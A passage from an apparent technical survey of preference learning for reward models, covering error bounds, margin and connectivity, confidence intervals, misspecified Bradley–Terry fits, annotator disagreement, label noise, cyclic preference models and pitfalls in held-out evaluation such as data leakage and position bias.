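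Luo and colleagues also bound the true reward lost by always choosing the response with the highest estimated score. Without further assumptions, this bound is the cube root of the term above, so halving it in the ten-input example takes about two million times as many comparisons. The bound shrinks faster if judges have clear preferences, meaning that there are few prompts for which the best response beats a rival with a probability close to one half. In the most favourable case, halving the bound takes 128 times as many comparisons. Clear preferences help any estimator, because small errors in the scores then seldom change which response scores highest.

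Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, extend the √(m/n) rate to nonlinear models, with m now the number of *parameters*. An earlier bound for such models by Zhu and colleagues included a term that did not shrink with more data. The new proof requires bounded derivatives, a true reward that the model can represent and a sufficiently small parameter space. The gradients of the recorded score differences must also span every direction in that space. This is impossible when there are more parameters than comparisons, so the theorem doesn't apply to a billion-parameter network trained on 40,000 pairs.

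Sun and colleagues prove a convergence rate that also slows sharply as the number of inputs grows. They divide errors in probability by p(1 − p) to get errors in score, and conclude that comparisons should be between responses of fairly similar quality. This is consistent with their earlier finding in favour of pairs from different prompts, because those experiments tested only whether the model could pick a good response, which requires the right order but not accurate score differences.

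No bound here gives a usable number of comparisons for a large network. A developer can learn more by training on a quarter, half and all of the comparisons and checking whether the loss on held-out pairs is still falling as the dataset grows.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues cover measuring and ordering in one analysis. The *margin* of a pair is the true difference between its scores. If the error in the estimated difference is smaller than the margin, the model ranks the pair correctly.

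*Connectivity* extends the spectral gap to any family of reward functions. Take two functions f and g from the family and compute

(average squared disagreement about score differences on recorded pairs) / (variance of f − g over test responses to the same prompt)

The connectivity λ is the lowest value this ratio can take. When λ is low, two reward functions can agree almost perfectly on the recorded pairs but disagree about the test responses. When each item has its own score, λ is equivalent to the spectral gap. For linear scores, it is the smallest eigenvalue of a covariance matrix. In the example with lists and sources, suppose half of the test responses cite a source. If two reward functions differ only in their weights for citing, and those weights differ by 1, their average squared disagreement on the recorded pairs is 0.01 and the variance of their difference on the test responses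 is 0.25, so λ is at most 0.04.

If the true reward belongs to the family and scores are bounded, the average squared error in test score differences is at most a constant times (complexity of the family)/λ. The complexity term, which measures how well the family can fit random labels, usually shrinks like 1/√n. This is slower than the m/n that Zhu and colleagues prove for the squared error of linear scores. For any threshold k, it follows that

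accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − (average squared error)/k²

For example, if 90% of test pairs have margins of at least 1 and the average squared error is 0.1, the model ranks at least 80% of the pairs correctly.

Pukdee and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 possible responses and a small network as the true reward. In one test, they kept the order of the responses but spaced their scores evenly, which widened the smallest margins. With few comparisons, this raised accuracy substantially, mostly on the closest pairs, and the gain shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

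Another test kept the true reward fixed and varied the rejected responses from "easy negatives" with low scores to "hard negatives" with high scores. Both extremes reduced connectivity. Datasets with low connectivity consistently had poor accuracy, but so did some with high connectivity. This fits the definition, since λ describes the two reward functions hardest to tell apart, and the true one may be easier to learn. Choosing the rejected responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy only when margins were already large.

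They then trained four linear reward models on frozen Llama 3.1 8B representations, each with 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset. They tested all four on the same UltraFeedback prompts, using labels from a strong existing reward model.

| Training data | Learned margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8 |
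| Stanford Human Preferences | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2 |

Pukdee and colleagues conclude that good accuracy needs both connectivity and margin. Stanford Human Preferences, which consists of Reddit comments, has the highest connectivity and gives higher accuracy than the two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. UltraFeedback has lower connectivity but a larger margin, and it gives the highest accuracy. Four datasets are too few to establish the pattern, though, and PKU-SafeRLHF gives slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF with about a quarter of the connectivity. UltraFeedback also had an advantage because its training and test prompts came from the same source. The margins come from the fitted models, and if they are in ordinary score units, differences of 9 to 11 imply a preference probability close to 1 for almost every pair. Overfitting is a more likely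 cause than such strong agreement among judges.

Margin and connectivity can also conflict. Many developers build pairs by "Best-of-N" sampling, in which a language model writes N responses, a judge picks the best, and that response is paired with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the score the fit recovers if the judge never errs and the rejected response is a fresh, independent draw. When there are many possible responses, each improbable, this score is close to (N − 1) log F plus a constant, where F is the share of responses that are no better than the one being scored. The gap in score between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.6 for N = 2 and 8.8 for N = 16, although the responses and the judge are the same.

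A large N makes pairs easier to order but leaves out part of the range of quality. With N = 2, the winner is below the median a quarter of the time. With N = 16, this happens about once in 65,000 draws, so comparisons between two mediocre responses almost disappear. The paper recommends a larger N when labels are scarce and a smaller one when labels are plentiful and generating responses is the main cost. For someone choosing among finished datasets, a high N is a warning if the model will have to score ordinary responses as well as excellent ones.

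### When preferences are nearly certain

Comparisons with a very weak item reveal little about which of two strong items is better. Suppose A beats B with probability 0.99, and C beats B with probability 0.98. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of A beating C are 99/49, or about 2 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.67. But small changes in the first number have large effects on the result. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, move it about 1% either way. At 0.9801, A beats C with probability 0.50. At 0.9999, the probability is 0.995. (They print 0.96, but their formula gives 0.995.)

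The sensitivity is a ratio of two quantities of information:

change in P(A beats C) per unit change in P(A beats B) = p_AC(1 − p_AC) / ( p_AB(1 − p_AB) )

Here p_AC and p_AB are the two probabilities, and the ratio is 0.22/0.0099 ≈ 22. Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this instability extends beyond the logistic formula. Any smooth, symmetric model in which the probability rises from 0 to 1 with the score difference can be arbitrarily sensitive when preferences are extreme.

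Suppose A and C are two good answers in a language-model dataset, and B is an answer full of gibberish. A and C are each compared with B 100 times, but never with each other, and C beats B 98 times. The estimated probability that A beats C is then 0.50 if A beats B 98 times, 0.67 if A wins 99 times, and 1 if A wins all 100, so a single vote can change the estimate substantially. With 99 wins for A, the standard error of the difference between A and C is about 1.2 in log-odds, from 200 comparisons. Twenty direct comparisons of A with C would reduce it to about 0.5.

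### Computing a confidence interval

For separate scores or a linear score, a 95% confidence interval takes four steps:

1. Fit the model and compute the probability p̂ₖ that it gives to the recorded label in each record.
2. Add up p̂ₖ(1 − p̂ₖ) δₖδₖᵀ over all records to get the information matrix.
3. Invert the matrix. If every item has its own score, first set one score to zero and remove its row and column.
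4. For two responses whose features differ by u, the variance of the estimated score difference is uᵀ(inverse)u. Go 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, and apply σ to both ends to get an interval for the probability.

If one item wins seven of ten comparisons against another, the estimated difference between their Bradley–Terry scores is 0.85 with a standard error of 0.69, so the 95% interval for its probability of winning runs from 0.38 to 0.90. With 700 wins in 1,000 comparisons, the interval runs from 0.67 to 0.73.

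This method assumes that the log-likelihood is nearly symmetric around its peak, which is not true for lopsided pairs. For 99 wins out of 100, it gives an interval for the score difference of 2.6 to 6.6. Taking every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the maximum is usually more reliable, and gives 3.1 to 7.5. A common alternative is the bootstrap, which refits the model to many random samples of the records, drawn with replacement, and measures the spread of the estimates. It also works poorly here, since 37% of these samples contain no loss and so give an infinite estimate. A ridge penalty keeps the estimates finite but shrinks them, so an interval centred on them can miss the true difference.

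An item's rank depends on all the scores at once, so intervals for the scores don't directly give an interval for the rank. For ranks, Fang and colleagues point to the Gaussian multiplier bootstrap, which gives the records random weights instead of resampling them.

When every layer of a network is trained, the information matrix is too large to invert, and it has no inverse if there are more parameters than records. Treating the last layer's features as fixed makes the four steps possible, but the resulting intervals do not account for any error in the features.

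### When the intervals are too narrow

All these calculations count each label as separate evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, with no annotator effects, among the Bradley–Terry assumptions that real data often violate. In the derivation by Sun and colleagues, each judgement has a new random bias, whereas an annotator who always prefers longer answers has the same bias every time.

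Suppose ten annotators cast 100 votes each on A against B, and two votes by the same annotator have a correlation of 0.05. The variance is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times what the usual formula for independent votes gives. The correct confidence interval is 2.4 times as wide, and the 1,000 votes provide about as much information as 168 independent ones. Repeated prompts have a similar effect. A thousand pairs from ten prompts can give a precise estimate of how much length matters for those ten but leave its effect on other prompts uncertain.

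Splitting rankings into pairs also overstates the evidence. For rankings of nine equally good responses, it makes the standard errors too small by a factor of 1.8. Zhu and colleagues give the correct large-sample variance, known as a sandwich formula:

H⁻¹ G H⁻¹

H is the usual information matrix. To get G, we add up the gradients of all the pairs in one ranking, multiply this total by its transpose, and sum the results over rankings. If the pairs are independent, G is close to H and the formula reduces to the usual one.

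The same correction works for annotators or prompts if the gradients are summed within each one. An analyst can also use the bootstrap, resampling whole annotators or prompts instead of single records. Both methods need many annotators or prompts to be reliable. Even 100,000 votes from five annotators provide very little evidence about how a sixth would vote.

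## What the estimate means when the preference model is wrong

Most of the error calculations so far assume that some setting of the parameters gives the true preference probabilities. If no setting does, the model is misspecified, and more data cannot make all its probabilities right. As the dataset grows, the maximum-likelihood estimate still approaches the Bradley–Terry model closest to the true preferences on average over the recorded pairs. The estimate therefore depends on which pairs the dataset contains.

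### Closest on which pairs?

Let p be the true probability that a label favours the first response in a pair, and q the model's probability. The expected loss on that pair is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q), which equals a term that doesn't involve the model plus the KL divergence between the two probabilities. Pukdee and colleagues average this over the whole dataset:

expected loss = constant + Σ w · KL(p ‖ q), summed over pairs

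where w is the share of records that compare the pair. With unlimited data, the fit minimises this sum, provided that training reaches the minimum. Gopalan and colleagues' result for DPO is a special case, and the same weighting by number of records applies to separate scores, linear scores and reward networks.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. When each item has its own score, minimizing the loss makes each item's expected number of wins equal its actual number. If the dataset compares all three pairs equally often, every item wins half its comparisons, so the scores are equal and every fitted probability is 0.5. If the dataset never compares A with C, A's fitted score is 0.85 above B's, and B's is 0.85 above C's. The model then predicts that A beats C 84% of the time, but the true rate is 30%.

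| Records comparing A with C, relative to each other pair | Fitted probability that A beats C (truth: 0.30) |
|---|---|
| As many | 0.50 |
| Half as many | 0.60 |
| A tenth as many | 0.78 |
| None | 0.84 |

The fit in the last row matches every recorded pair perfectly. A perfect fit is always possible when the comparison graph has no loops, because the scores can then reproduce any preference probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A language-model dataset with one pair per prompt has no loops, so any misfit there must come from the parameters that the prompts share.

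Pukdee and colleagues tested the result on simulated preferences among 16 responses. They started with preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, then added cycles that left each response's total wins unchanged, so the closest Bradley–Terry model kept the original scores. As the dataset grew from 128 to 131,072 records, the typical error in the scores fell from 0.25 to 0.07, much as it did without the cycles. The average error in the preference probabilities fell only from 0.102 to 0.066, compared with 0.069 to 0.028 without the cycles. This error was still falling at the largest sample, but it cannot reach zero because no Bradley–Terry model can represent the cycles.

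### When winners and losers are independent

Some ways of building a dataset guarantee that the Bradley–Terry model holds. Pukdee and colleagues prove that it does if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser are independent draws from two distributions, p⁺ and p⁻. The score is then

r(x, y) = log( p⁺(y|x) / p⁻(y|x) )

For example, a developer might take every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. If the strong model writes A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the weak model writes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the scores are 1.10, 0 and −1.61. Among records that contain both A and C, A wins at odds of (0.6 × 0.5) to (0.1 × 0.2), or 15 to 1, exactly as the scores predict.

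The preference model is correct here, but the score measures how typical a response is of the strong model. If the strong model opens more of its answers with a greeting, greetings raise the score whether or not anyone likes them.

Independence between the winning and losing responses is sufficient for the Bradley–Terry model to hold, but not necessary. Suppose the same language model generates both responses and a judge chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry formula. The Bradley–Terry model then holds by assumption, but the winner and loser are dependent because a mediocre winner has probably beaten a poor response.

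Edited pairs, in which someone improves a response and records the new version as the winner, break independence because the winner depends on the loser. They can also create cycles. One editor might add detail to A and produce B, another might shorten B to C, and a third might find C too curt and turn it back into A. Pukdee and colleagues treat such editing as a sign that the model may be wrong, and note that independence is hard to test for in data as complex as text.

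### When the curve isn't logistic

A link function turns a score difference into a preference probability. The Bradley–Terry model uses the logistic function, but Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that the link is some increasing function, the same for every pair. To test the consequences, he uses the link

½ σ(4(d − s)) + ½ σ(4(d + s))

This is logistic at s = 0. At s = 1.5, judges prefer the better response 56% of the time when the true scores differ by one point and 94% of the time when they differ by two. Suppose C, B and A have true scores of 0, 1 and 3, and the dataset compares C with B and B with A. A Bradley–Terry fit then ranks the three responses correctly but estimates the two gaps as 0.24 and 2.76 instead of 1 and 2.

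Kallus's aim is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed divergence of the reference policy. That policy stays the same if every reward doubles, so there is no need to know the scale of the rewards. As in DPO, each candidate policy implies a reward difference t for every record. If the best policy is among the candidates, the preference probability under it is an unknown increasing function of t. He proposes three ways to find it:

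- **Fit the best increasing curve.** For each candidate policy, sort the records by t and find the increasing curve that makes the labels most probable. If the sorted labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the method averages the two that are out of order and returns 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The chosen policy is the one with the highest likelihood. Kallus proves that it converges to the best policy but gives no rate, and the likelihood is hard to optimise because it changes unevenly with the parameters.
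- **Fit a smooth curve.** Estimate the probability at each t by averaging the labels of records with similar values. Small errors in this curve have only a second-order effect on the policy. The curve may slope the wrong way, so a final step checks that higher values of t go with wins.
- **Rank the records.** Choose the policy whose values of t best separate the records that the second response won from those that the first won. This needs no curve. In practice, Kallus replaces the ranking criterion with a smooth logistic loss, which makes the method partly dependent on the logistic shape again.

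All three methods need comparisons that form loops. If judges compare A with B, B with C and A with C, the score difference between A and C must equal the sum of the other two differences. This limits how much the scores and the link function can change together without changing the predicted preferences. The methods also fail if the link function differs between pairs, for example because judges are more consistent about arithmetic than about poetry.

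In simulations with ten possible responses and 1,000 comparisons, all the methods did well when the link was logistic. DPO got steadily worse as s rose, while the smooth-curve method did best throughout. Kallus then trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, on 5,000 prompts, with labels simulated from a reward model. DPO again got worse, but this time the ranking method was the most stable of the new methods. He ran this experiment only four times and advises reading the results qualitatively.

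These experiments show how an unusual link function would affect the estimate, but not that human judgments follow one. The logistic and normal curves usually fit real comparisons about equally well, so an unusual link function may be a less common problem than disagreement among annotators.

### When annotators want different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the model, such as the annotator's identity or the instruction the annotator followed. In HH-RLHF, some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, and a reward model trained on both sets of comparisons has no input indicating which criterion was used.

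With unlimited data, uniformly random pairs and a freely fitted score for each item, a pooled Bradley–Terry fit provably orders items by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another item. This is because the fit matches each item's expected number of wins to its observed number, and the expected number rises with the item's score. Real datasets don't meet all these conditions, so fits to them only resemble Borda counts.

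Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its Borda count is 0.6. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its count is 0.7. The fit therefore puts B first and gives A a 42% chance of beating B, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Without C in the dataset, the fit would put A first.

This gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If A's supporters falsely rank C above B, B's count falls to 0.4 and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that such misreporting could influence deployed models.

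A pooled fit also loses information about how strongly people feel. In an example from the same paper, an AI assistant helps school students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the assistant mention it less. The majority gains slightly, while some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

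Suppose each annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, with 80% scoring the answer that mentions the grant 1 point lower than the other answer and 20% scoring it 10 points higher. The average difference is 1.2 points in favour of mentioning the grant. But the pooled probability of preferring that answer is 0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 1.00 = 0.42, so the fitted difference is −0.34. This happens because each comparison counts as one vote, however strong the preference. *The Sign Estimator* likewise criticises standard fits for giving weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

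*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous comparisons are not enough to recover people's average score. Averaging also assumes that one person's points are comparable with another's, so the average may not be the right target.

### What anonymous votes leave open

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, give a short proof that binary choices can't reveal the mixture of preferences. Let half the annotators have linear weights β and the other half −β, so that they value every feature in opposite ways. The pooled probability for any pair is

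½ σ(d) + ½ σ(−d) = ½

whatever β is. With one comparison per annotator, even infinitely many annotators can't distinguish a bitterly divided population from an indifferent one.

A third explanation for a 50–50 vote is that everyone sees a tie but the form requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that anonymous forced choices determine only the overall balance of opinion, so they can't distinguish lasting disagreement, random variation and hidden ties. A developer might personalise the model if the disagreement is lasting, average out the noise if the variation is random, and ask a better question if people see a tie.

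Two changes to data collection would separate them. One is to ask the same annotator about a pair twice. Suppose two annotators disagree about a pair 42% of the time, but an annotator contradicts their own earlier choice only 12% of the time. If the repeated answers are independent apart from the annotator's stable views, the 30-point gap can only come from lasting differences between people. The other is to let annotators abstain, which reveals ties directly. Saravanan and colleagues tested these changes only on simulated data, with 512 anonymous labels per pair and up to 64 extra observations of each kind. Real datasets rarely have more than a handful of labels per pair, so an analyst could realistically estimate only averages over many pairs.

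Another solution, which Chidambaram and colleagues point to, is to have each annotator choose the best of three responses. Suppose the responses score 1, 0 and −1 for half the annotators and −1, 0 and 1 for the other half. Every pair still splits 50–50, but only 24% choose the middle response, compared with 33% if everyone were indifferent. If the scores were 3, 0 and −3, 5% would choose it. The middle response's share therefore shows how divided people are. They cite a theorem from econometrics showing that such choices identify the whole distribution of preferences if scores are linear in the features and the features vary enough.

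If the dataset records who made each choice, a mixture model can use all of an annotator's choices together. Chidambaram and colleagues' method, EM-DPO, trains one policy for each of several annotator types and alternates between two steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's type from how well each policy predicts that person's choices. Suppose two types are equally common and an annotator made three choices. If one policy gives those choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the other gives 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, the products are 0.336 and 0.10. The annotator belongs to the first type with probability 0.77.
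2. Retrain each policy on all the records, weighted by these probabilities, and update the share of each type.

The developer has to choose the number of types, and annotators with few records remain hard to classify.

A less ambitious option is to estimate a *distribution* of scores for each response, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do. A wide distribution suggests that hidden context matters, though it doesn't identify the groups. On HH-RLHF, their method detected the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Penalising responses with widely spread scores made the model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around a chatbot's safety training.

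### Wrong labels

Annotators also make plain mistakes. Suppose each label has the same probability e of being flipped, whatever the responses. The probability that the recorded label favours A is then

e + (1 − 2e) σ(d)

Label smoothing changes its targets in the same way. With e = 0.1, the fitted difference for any single pair never exceeds 2.20:

| True difference | True probability | Probability after 10% flips | Fitted difference |
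|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 2.05 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 2.18 |

Random flips shrink large differences more than small ones, which can reverse the order of items that judges never compared directly, even though the better response still wins each pair more than half the time. Suppose A is 4 points above C, and B is 3 points above C. The dataset compares A directly with C, but connects B to C through an item halfway between them. After 10% flips, A's fitted lead over C is 2.05, while B's is 1.12 + 1.12 = 2.24, so the fit puts B above A. More data of the same kind would make this mistake more certain.

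One correction replaces σ(d) in the likelihood with e + (1 − 2e)σ(d), which greatly reduces the influence of labels that contradict a confident prediction. If the model puts the recorded loser 6 points ahead, the gradient with respect to d has magnitude 1.0 under the ordinary loss but only 0.02 under the corrected loss, because the corrected likelihood implies that the label is probably a mistake. The corrected loss is no longer convex, though, so training can get stuck in a poor solution.

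Another correction keeps the loss convex by adjusting it so that, averaged over the random flips, it equals the loss on clean labels:

−log σ(d) − ( e / (1 − 2e) ) · d

For e = 0.1, the added term is −0.125d. This term falls without limit as the score difference d grows, so a network that can memorise individual labels will overfit even faster than before. Label smoothing adds a term of the opposite sign, +εd, so it further shrinks differences that flipped labels have already made too small.

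Both corrections require an estimate of e, and ordinary labels may not provide one. A 68% vote for A could mean a true preference of 73% with 10% flips, or a true preference of 68% with none. Including pairs with an obvious right answer gives a direct estimate, but annotators may make more mistakes on harder pairs. Overestimating e can make the estimated score difference infinite. This happens, for example, if the labels have no errors and A wins 95% of the time, because a model that assumes 10% flips can't produce a probability above 0.9. Kallus's methods don't require knowing e, since uniform flips only change the shape of the link.

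Labeling errors do more damage when they favor one kind of response than when they are random. Suppose that on 20% of records the annotator doesn't read the responses and picks the longer one. If 40% of careful readers would prefer the longer response, it wins 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 52% of the labels, so the fitted model prefers it even though most careful readers don't. A developer who knew the 20% rate could correct this by subtracting 0.2 from the longer response's win rate and dividing by 0.8. Otherwise, the usual option is to include length as a feature when fitting and ignore its weight when scoring new responses, but this also removes any real preference for detail.

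A bias towards the first response is easier to handle. If the order is random and 20% of annotators always pick the first response, response A's probability of winning changes from p to 0.8p + 0.1, which is the same as flipping 10% of the labels at random.

### Models that allow cycles

The most direct alternative to giving each response a single score is a network that reads both responses together and outputs a preference probability. It can represent any cycle of preferences, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks. Comparing every pair among 500 responses takes 124,750 runs of the network, whereas a reward model needs 500. The prediction also depends on which response comes first, even if the developers shuffle the order in training.

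Their own model gives each response a short list of numbers. In the simplest version, response i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the log-odds of preferring i to j are

aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so their order doesn't matter. If every b is 1, the expression becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley–Terry model. Placing A, B and C at equal distances around a circle of radius 0.99 produces the cycle of 70% preferences, because each then beats the next with log-odds of 0.85. With more numbers per response, the model can represent any set of pairwise preferences, and the network still runs only once per response.

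Zhang and colleagues report that their model beat a Bradley–Terry reward model on RewardBench. It also predicted a set of cyclic preferences built for the test almost perfectly, while the Bradley–Terry model did no better than chance. The cyclic test shows that the model can represent cycles, but it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary preference data. Cycles can arise even if every annotator is consistent. If three equal groups rank the answers A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B, then two thirds of annotators prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A.

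The extra flexibility makes it harder to predict pairs that nobody compared. If the dataset contains only A–B and B–C comparisons, the two-number model can fit them while assigning any probability to A beating C. Bradley–Terry predicts 84%, which may be wrong, but the two-number model needs further assumptions to give a definite prediction.

The meaning of "the best response" also becomes unclear. Zhang and colleagues describe choosing a policy as a game between two policies, each chosen to win against the other. In the 70% cycle, a policy that always writes A wins only 30% of the time against one that always writes C. The safest policy writes each answer a third of the time, which wins half the time against any opponent. Another approach scores responses by how often they beat a fixed opponent, but the ranking then depends on the opponent. For example, C scores highest against a policy that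 always writes A, while A scores highest against one that always writes B.

### Is the right order enough?

A common reply to these problems is that the probabilities don't matter if the responses are in the right order. Sun and colleagues made this argument for their classifier.

A misspecified fit often still gets the order right. If every pair is equally common and each response has its own score, A scores above B whenever A beats B more than half the time and does at least as well as B against every other response. The Borda example didn't meet these conditions because B did much better than A against C, and the example with random flips didn't meet them because some pairs were more common than others.

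But the right order is not enough for training a policy, because training improves an *average* reward and may have to trade a gain on one response against a loss on another. In the earlier example of judges who barely notice a one-point difference, the true scores of C, B and A were 0, 1 and 3, and the fitted scores were 0, 0.24 and 3.00. Suppose a policy can either always write B, or write A a quarter of the time and C otherwise. The true average reward is 1 for the first option and 0.75 for the second. The fitted averages are 0.24 and 0.75, so training would choose the second option, even though the fitted scores put every pair of responses in the right order.

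Kallus points out that two reward functions can agree on which response is better in every pair and still lead to different optimal policies. He still considers a policy trained only to get these rankings right valuable, because it is optimal for *some* reward function that agrees with the true one on every pair.

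## Testing a fitted model on data it has not seen

A high training likelihood is weak evidence that a reward model is good, because a large network can fit wrong labels as easily as right ones. Most faults show up only on comparisons the model was not fitted to, and only if the developer has kept those comparisons properly separate from the training data.

### Splitting the data

Moving a random tenth of the records into a test set leaks information between the training and test sets when records are related. Suppose judges ranked four responses to each prompt and the dataset stores the six resulting pairs. After a random split, all but about one in 100,000 test pairs share a prompt with some training pair. If the training set contains A over B and B over C, a network that has memorised those texts will get A over C right, but that result is not evidence of accuracy on new prompts.

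*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects a serious case of leakage between training and test data. Kirin had trained a probe (a small classifier that reads a language model's internal representations) on HH-RLHF, and it seemed to pick the preferred reply 84.5% of the time. But each pair was in the data twice, once as a feature difference and once with the sign reversed, and the random split often put one copy in the training set and the other in the test set. A linear probe that gets one copy right automatically gets the other right. After Kirin kept both copies of each pair in the same set and fixed a separate truncation error, accuracy was 61.5%.

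Accuracy far below chance is a sign of leakage, as is accuracy that looks too good. A second probe labelled single replies as preferred or rejected, and only 21.75% of its labels were right. For 74% of the test replies, the other reply in the pair was in the training set with the opposite label, and the probe tended to give the test reply that same label.

Assigning all comparisons that share a prompt to the same set prevents overlap between training and test prompts. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pooled two public datasets and treated prompts as identical if the user's last message differed only in capitals, spacing or character encoding. This left a training set of 95,017 pairs and a development set of 1,838 pairs, with no prompts in common. Paraphrases of the same prompt could still appear in both sets. Public datasets also contain prompts taken from one another,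 so checking for shared prompts matters more when they are merged. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026), 2,245 of the 24,806 pairs reserved for the final test had prompts that also appeared in the training, validation or earlier test data.

A test set split by prompt still contains annotators and source models that appeared in training. Holding out some annotators as well shows whether the model can predict a new person's votes, but combining the two splits discards a lot of data. If a developer reserves a tenth of the prompts and a tenth of the annotators, about 1% of the records are new in both respects, and the 18% that are new in only one must be discarded. It is usually more practical to run two separate tests, one on new prompts and one on new annotators.

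### Log-likelihood beside accuracy

Suppose two models favour the same response in each of ten held-out pairs, and both agree with eight of the ten labels. The only difference is that the second model's scores are three times as far apart within each pair.

| | Cautious model | Overconfident model |
|---|---|---|
| Score difference in every pair | 1.39 | 4.16 |
| Probability given to the favoured response | 0.80 | 0.985 |
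| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Loss on each of the eight correct pairs | 0.22 | 0.016 |
| Loss on each of the two wrong pairs | 1.61 | 4.17 |
| Average loss | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The average loss is the negative of the average log-likelihood. A model that gave every pair a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. The overconfident model has a higher loss than this, and nearly all of it comes from two pairs.

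Dividing all the scores by one constant, chosen to minimise the loss on a separate validation set, corrects this fault. Here the constant is 3. The division changes no ranking, so it makes no difference when picking the best of several responses. It does affect policy training, because dividing the reward by 3 has the same effect as tripling β, the strength of the KL penalty.

Both measures have sampling error. An accuracy of 70% on 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. When two models are tested on the same pairs, the standard error of the difference between them is better computed from the pair-by-pair differences, because the models tend to fail on the same hard pairs.

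### Calibration

A model is calibrated if, among pairs where it gives the favoured response a probability of 0.8, the labels agree 80% of the time. To check this, group the held-out pairs by predicted probability and compare each group's average prediction with what happened:

| Average prediction | Pairs | Share of labels that agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 300 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.68 |
| 0.95 | 400 | 0.80 |

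The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of pairs: 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.084. Most of it comes from the pairs this model is most confident about.

*Know What You Don't Know* (2025) warns that a predictor can get a perfect calibration error by giving every input the same average probability. The cautious model above does this, so its calibration error is zero even though it doesn't separate easy pairs from hard ones. A useful extra check is to drop the pairs on which the model is least certain and see whether accuracy rises. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a model that outputs a distribution of scores for each response. Dropping the 30% most uncertain pairs raised its accuracy on one helpfulness test from 80.8% to 88.1%.

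Some models also give lower and upper bounds for each probability. *RewardUQ* (2026) tests these bounds by measuring how far the lower bounds lie above the observed frequencies and how far the upper bounds lie below them. Bounds of 0 and 1 would always pass this test, so the width of the intervals matters too.

Calibration and accuracy often improve together. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark where one of four responses is correct. The better-calibrated models generally ranked higher, but the link was weaker for mathematics and for following exact instructions. The benchmark's labels mark correct answers, so a model can be well calibrated on it and still mispredict how people's votes would split.

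### The ceiling set by disagreement

Disagreement between annotators limits how accurately any model can predict a single annotator's vote. *Diffusion Reward Models* reports that annotators agree about 63% of the time on HH-RLHF. If a share m of people hold the majority view on every pair, two of them agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is about 0.63 when m is 0.75. A perfect model would then be right about 75% of the time. If instead 26% of pairs are unanimous and the rest are evenly split, two annotators still agree 63% of the time, but a perfect model is right only 63% of the time. The highest achievable accuracy is between these two figures.

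An accuracy above the ceiling suggests a mistake in the test. Kirin's first version reported 95.2% on HH-RLHF for a larger evaluator, which should have been a warning. The ceiling is higher if the test labels are majority votes, and it differs between kinds of question. In MultiPref, *Diffusion Reward Models* by Wang and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides on overall preference in 46% of pairs, but were fully consistent on harmlessness in 87%.

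### Probing for shortcuts

Kirin's 95.2% accuracy came from a model that reads both replies together and had always been tested with the preferred reply first. A rerun in that order gave 94.9%. With the replies swapped, accuracy fell to 19.2%, because the model favoured whichever reply came first in three quarters of pairs. Averaging over both orders gave 64.7%. Kirin's original check had found that swapping the replies moved the score in the opposite direction, but that check couldn't detect a constant bonus for the first reply. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of legal preferences, runs its generative judges in both orders because of this kind of position bias. The problem doesn't arise for a reward model that scores each reply separately.

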